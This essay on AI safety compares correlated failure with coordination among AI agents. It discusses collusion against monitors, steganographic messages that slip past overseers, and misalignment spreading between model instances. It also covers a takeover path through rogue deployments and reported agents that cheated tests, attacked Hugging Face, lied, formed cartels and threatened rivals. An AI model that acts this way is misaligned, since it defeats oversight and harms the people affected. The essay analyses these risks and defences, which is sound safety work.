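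Hammond and colleagues do not rank correlated behavior against coordination as a possible cause of catastrophe. They sort failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Agents fail to cooperate in both miscoordination, where they have the same goal, and conflict, where their goals differ. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete or to check one another. Correlated failure is not a separate category, but they treat similarity between agents as one of several conditions that make failures more likely. They also note that some risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their goals.

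### Many systems failing at once

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes a catastrophe that begins when many automated systems fail together. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence would perform well because doing so gains it more influence. At first, such systems would mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. People would deal with these failures but keep handing over more work, until they depended on so many automated systems that they could not recover if a large share failed at once.

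Christiano expects the final failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems react badly to the shock, and their failures create conditions that were absent from other systems' training. Those systems then fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes.

Such a cascade might give little warning. Suppose 100 identical systems each keep working as long as fewer than ten others have failed. A shock that knocks out nine causes no further failures, but one that knocks out ten brings down the other 90. Christiano similarly argues that people who stop every small failure early may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger.

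One objection is that people can repair broken systems. CrowdStrike and OpenAI both soon withdrew their faulty updates, and software that has merely broken does not resist repair. Systems that fail without a common aim may also interfere with one another, as instances of Anthropic's Claude did when they sabotaged one another over conflicting tasks.

But the developers could make those repairs because they still controlled the software and had working tools. In Christiano's scenario, the police, the armed forces and the companies that would make repairs are themselves automated. He finds it hard to see how people could withstand such a failure unless they had already made a large and possibly expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines. Conflict among the systems might not help either, because people might still be unable to remove the winners.

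This reply is strongest if some of the systems seek influence. Christiano writes that a correlated failure differs from an ordinary accident or war mainly because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards. Without them, such a failure could kill many people, but the survivors would have a better chance of rebuilding.

Because the systems seek influence, the scenario also involves a kind of coordination. If one system seizes resources while everything else works normally, people will probably shut it down. It gains only if so many others fail or rebel that people cannot respond, so its choice depends partly on what it expects the others to do. The systems could coordinate without exchanging messages if each treated a war or a blackout as the signal to act, much as two players can use a focal point to pick the same number. Systems that fail only because conditions have become unfamiliar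 are not coordinating in this sense, since they would fail whatever they expected of the others.

### Whether capable systems would collude

Many plans for controlling very capable AI systems use one system to check another. In adversarial training, for example, one model may look for inputs that make another misbehave. Hammond and colleagues warn that such methods may fail if the checker secretly cooperates with the system it checks. Some researchers argue that several superintelligent systems, ones far more capable than people, would inevitably collude and act as one.

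Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, rejects this view in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts an argument from a 2019 technical report. Drexler argues that designers can make collusion difficult by using many systems with different training, knowledge and tasks. Collusion is harder still if information can flow only through a few narrow channels, and if each system answers a question once with no memory of earlier rounds. The most useful condition is that a single defector can ruin the plan, as when one honest critic exposes a false answer.

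Suppose 20 AI reviewers check a deceptive answer, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. All of them stay silent about 1% of the time if they decide independently, but 80% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike. Adding reviewers therefore helps only if they differ, and similar training can defeat this safeguard even if no reviewer intends to cooperate.

OpenAI's test before the attack on Hugging Face met most of the conditions that make collusion easier, according to Drexler's argument.

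| Condition that favors collusion | The agents in OpenAI's test |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | No, about 1,200 used the main message board |
| The plan survives if some refuse | Yes, the attack continued after some agents withdrew |
| The systems are similar | Yes, about 95% of the attackers ran on one model |
| They can communicate freely | Yes, once they found the board |
| They act repeatedly and can see what others do | Yes, they posted results over several days |
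| They all know that these conditions hold | Partly, since they could read the same messages |

The large number of agents gave little protection. If each had had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, about 12 would have done so, but none did. The agents were not a random sample, because most came to the board while looking for ways to cheat. None of them had the job of catching cheats, as some would in a system that followed Drexler's advice.

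Critics answer that very capable systems would not need such favorable conditions. If all of them would gain by cooperating, each could work out that the others know this too, and they might find a way to do so that no human designer had thought of. Copies may not need to communicate, since most models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment cooperated without a message once they believed that the other player was similar enough.

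Systems can also hide messages in ordinary text, a technique called steganography. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Motwani and others in which GPT-4 sent hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Both models are now old. The success rate rose when the sender and receiver had background knowledge that the overseer lacked, and copies of a model may have such knowledge from their training.

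Drexler claims that designers can arrange AI systems so that collusion fails, not that AI systems never collude, so examples of collusion in badly arranged systems do not refute his claim. He also argues that a system clever enough to infer that others like it exist could infer that some are unlike it, have different information, and are assigned to catch it. It might then conclude that colluding is too risky. Similarity also does not guarantee successful cooperation. When GPT-5.2 believed that its partner was a copy, it relied on a signal that the partner could not interpret.

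Finding systems that differ enough is a more practical problem. Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers make more similar errors as they become more accurate. Programs written by different developers' newest models also worked well together in Chirra and colleagues' games. If capable models are converging, buying them from several vendors may protect less than Drexler's argument requires. Designers could still give the systems different tasks and information, which they control directly.

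### Misalignment that spreads between instances

Many accounts of AI takeover assume a scheming model, one that secretly pursues the same harmful goal wherever it runs. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) focuses on models that behave well in most contexts and pursue a harmful goal only in certain ones. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks the attack on Hugging Face was of this kind. The agents were strongly driven to pass a test, which was dangerous even without a hidden goal that persisted across contexts. When one instance goes wrong in this way, other instances of the model are likely to do the same.

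Anderson describes two ways this could happen. In the first, many agents work in the same environment, such as an AI company's shared codebase, and something there, such as a planted trigger, changes how all of them behave. The changes would then have a common cause. In the second, misaligned ideas pass from agent to agent. That requires a channel between agents but not necessarily coordination, because an agent can pick up a habit from a text without considering who wrote it or what the writer will do.

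Anderson considers these correlated failures less risky than coordinated schemers but thinks AI companies and outside evaluators underestimate them. A company may argue that its model is safe because tests found no consistent hidden goal, but such tests provide little evidence about a goal that arises only in a particular context after deployment.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how a dangerous goal that arises in very few runs could spread after a model is deployed. Suppose a model adopts such a goal in one run out of a million. A test of 10,000 runs has a 1% chance of including such a run, but a company that runs the model ten million times a day will get about ten of them daily. Ten isolated runs might do little damage, but an agent with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to recruit others. It could leave messages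 in shared files, change other instances' instructions or tamper with the servers that run them. The model would not have needed to deceive its testers, because it did not yet have the goal when they tested it.

According to Redwood Research, a less dangerous trait has already spread this way. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, where its instances could read earlier posts.

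Companies would plausibly notice such a spread early. Redwood Research considered the more dangerous version quite unlikely with models such as Claude Mythos Preview, because these models were unreliable, planned poorly over long periods and hid their actions badly. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and others, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents has so far been easy to mitigate. A company might also reason that because its last few models didn't behave this way, a slightly better one won't either.

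Redwood Research answers that models' abilities increase with each release, and that an agent without a good opportunity may not try. So the absence of earlier attempts would be weak evidence of safety. But agents that care only about their current task cannot wait for a better moment, so they may take more risks and give people some warning. OpenAI's agents fit this description, since they were trying to pass a test and made many of their plans in messages that investigators could read.

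Anderson also argues that groups of agents will tend to pursue more ambitious goals than the wider population of agents they form from, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck working alone, to look for help and to want influence over others. This loosely follows an argument by Hu and Mallen about how swarms of agents could indirectly lead to an AI takeover. The attack on Hugging Face supports only part of Anderson's argument. The agents mostly sought out others after getting stuck, but by Anderson's account the group kept to the modest goal of passing its tests.

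### Disagreement over the attack on Hugging Face

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the attack, wrote in August 2026 that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was comparing it with the typical publicly known case of cheating six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file.

Cotra expects such a takeover to begin inside an AI company. Agents would first set up a rogue deployment, in which they would keep running on the company's computers without its knowledge. They would then weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of how it trained later models. By that time, governments and armed forces might depend on those models too. Cotra thought the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment within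 six months.

Rao's essay on the incident describes a dispute between two camps. One sees the beginning of a machine civilization whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The other sees an ordinary security failure caused by poorly isolated software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the evidence for the first view, citing studies in which models wrote plausible reasoning that may have had nothing to do with how they reached their answers.

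This objection weakens claims about why the agents acted, but not the finding that they coordinated. That finding is based largely on what they did after reading one another's messages, such as dropping a plan when another agent vetoed it. The security explanation doesn't rule out coordination either. Better isolation would have prevented the attack, but the agents worked together after isolation failed.

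Newport's point matters more for Cotra's forecast, which depends on what future agents will want. OpenAI's agents tried to fool an automated scorer and, as Cotra acknowledges, made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could have hidden better, but concluding that a later group would choose to do so requires a further assumption.

### What different harms require

The writers disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. Christiano describes systems that break down together, while Cotra describes agents that carry out a long plan. The table below sorts harms by what the agents must do to cause them.

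| Harm | Can a common cause produce it? | Can coordination produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems fail at once | Yes, if both a flaw and its trigger are widespread | Yes, but it is not necessary |
| A run on a shared resource | Yes, if agents react alike to the same news | Yes, if each acts because it expects the others to |
| Different steps in a fixed order | Rarely, unless one agent can do them all or the agents already have a common plan | Yes |

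Either mechanism can cause a bank run. Suppose a bank has enough cash to pay 60 of its 100 customers at once, and each customer has an AI agent. If every agent withdraws its customer's money whenever it reads bad news, one false report can empty the bank, even though no agent has considered what the others will do. If each agent instead withdraws only when it expects at least 60 others to do so, the bank may survive the same report or collapse, depending on what the agents expect. Copies of one model would probably form the same expectation at the same time.

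In the second case the agents coordinate tacitly, even though most would be better off if nobody withdrew. The agents could prevent either kind of run by communicating to check the report or agree to wait. But communication could also start a run by spreading the false report or convincing each agent that the others were about to withdraw.

Harms that require different steps are harder to cause by similarity alone, since identical agents tend to repeat the same step, as in the earlier ten-step example. Such harms are also difficult for agents that communicate. Anthropic found that coordination becomes much harder when agents rely on one another's work. Searching for security flaws is easier to share, because a flaw missed by one agent does not spoil another's search. Anderson argues that a real attack benefits more from teamwork than a search does. A group can take more actions before the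 defenders respond and combine weaknesses that separate agents might never connect.

AI agents can carry out a harmful plan without having planned it themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and had then assigned them to separate Claude subagents. A subagent could do its part without knowing or expecting anything about the rest. The coordination came from the hackers and the system they had built. According to Anderson, Anthropic's monitoring failed because the attackers had spread the harmful task across the agents. A monitor that evaluates each agent separately can miss such a plan even if it interprets each action correctly.

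A takeover like the one Cotra fears would probably involve both coordination and correlated failure. Some agents would have to carry out different steps in order, and every monitor would have to miss or ignore them. The monitors could all fail because they shared a blind spot, without colluding. A fairly small amount of coordination among the attackers might then be enough.

### What varied models and closed channels would change

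If correlated failure and coordination are different, a remedy for one should leave much of the other in place. Using varied models is the natural remedy for a common cause, and Hammond and colleagues recommend it. The same reasoning applies to safety measures, since several layers of protection are useful only to the extent that they fail under different conditions (Dung and Mai, 2025). Anderson therefore recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from another family.

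Using different models does little to stop agents from exchanging messages. Two different OpenAI models used the board in the Hugging Face attack. Anderson adds a case from another developer. The UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. If a company bought agents from both developers, those agents could still find a common channel, and their different strengths might make the group more capable.

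Variety can also increase the danger when one failure is enough to cause harm. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If ten companies use the same model, there is a 1% chance that all ten have the flaw, and otherwise none does. If they use ten models whose flaws are independent, there is almost no chance that all ten are affected but a 9.6% chance that at least one is. Using different models is therefore safer if the harm requires all ten to fail, but more dangerous if a single compromised agent could release a dangerous secret.

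Cascades are a mixed case. The 100 identical systems in the earlier example could withstand any shock that disabled fewer than ten of them. If instead one system fails by itself, another fails after one failure, another after two, and so on up to 99, all 100 will fail in turn, even though the average system fails only after about 50 others have. More variety helps only if it leaves enough systems that can withstand the failures around them.

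Closing communication channels between AI agents would have kept OpenAI's agents from pooling what they learned about Hugging Face, and it would slow the spread of misaligned ideas from agent to agent. It would not have stopped the Claude models that attacked real companies, because each acted alone. It also does not prevent tacit coordination, which doesn't require communication.

Communication channels between agents are also difficult to close. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) expects more capable agents to find more ways to create their own communication systems, as OpenAI's agents did with a service that supplied software. Developers could disrupt hidden messages by rewording what agents write to one another, but Hammond and colleagues note that watermarks, a closely related way of marking text, have proved surprisingly resistant to rewording.

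If the danger is that agents all act alike, they may do more harm when they cannot communicate. They cannot take turns with a scarce resource or tell one another that a frightening report is false. Honest monitors also cannot combine small pieces of evidence that each would dismiss alone. A designer could allow some of this communication by giving agents a narrow official channel that people can read, though agents might use it for other purposes.

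A monitor from the agents' own model family is likely to share their blind spots, but one from another family may miss allusions that only models in the agents' family recognize. In Motwani and others' study, hidden messages escaped the overseer more often when the sender and receiver had information that the overseer lacked. Using one monitor of each kind would address both problems but cost more.

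Developers might instead train agents to resist pressure from other agents. Anderson describes a discouraging result from Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks, and the behavior disappeared when it left out both for Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that resists other agents' influence may therefore still collude with them when it expects to profit.

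Hammond and colleagues also recommend releasing updates gradually. This limits how many systems can fail at once and doesn't require more models. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to a few thousand computers first, it could have found the fault before millions crashed. But a gradual release also means that repairs take longer to reach everyone, and old and new versions can still communicate.

| Remedy | Failures from a common cause | Coordination through messages | Tacit coordination | Possible cost |
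|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied models | Fewer, if the models' errors differ | Little change | Harder, if agents can predict one another less well | Greater chance that at least one model has a serious flaw |
| Closed channels | Little change | Less | Little change | Agents cannot take turns or correct false reports |
| Gradual updates | Fewer systems fail at once | Little change | Little change | Repairs arrive later |

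Closing communication channels and varying the models are remedies that can also serve as experiments, but they do not separate a common cause from tacit coordination. Both would persist if every channel were closed, and varied models could weaken both by making agents' errors less alike and their predictions of one another less accurate. To tell the two apart, a developer would still have to change what each agent believes about the others.
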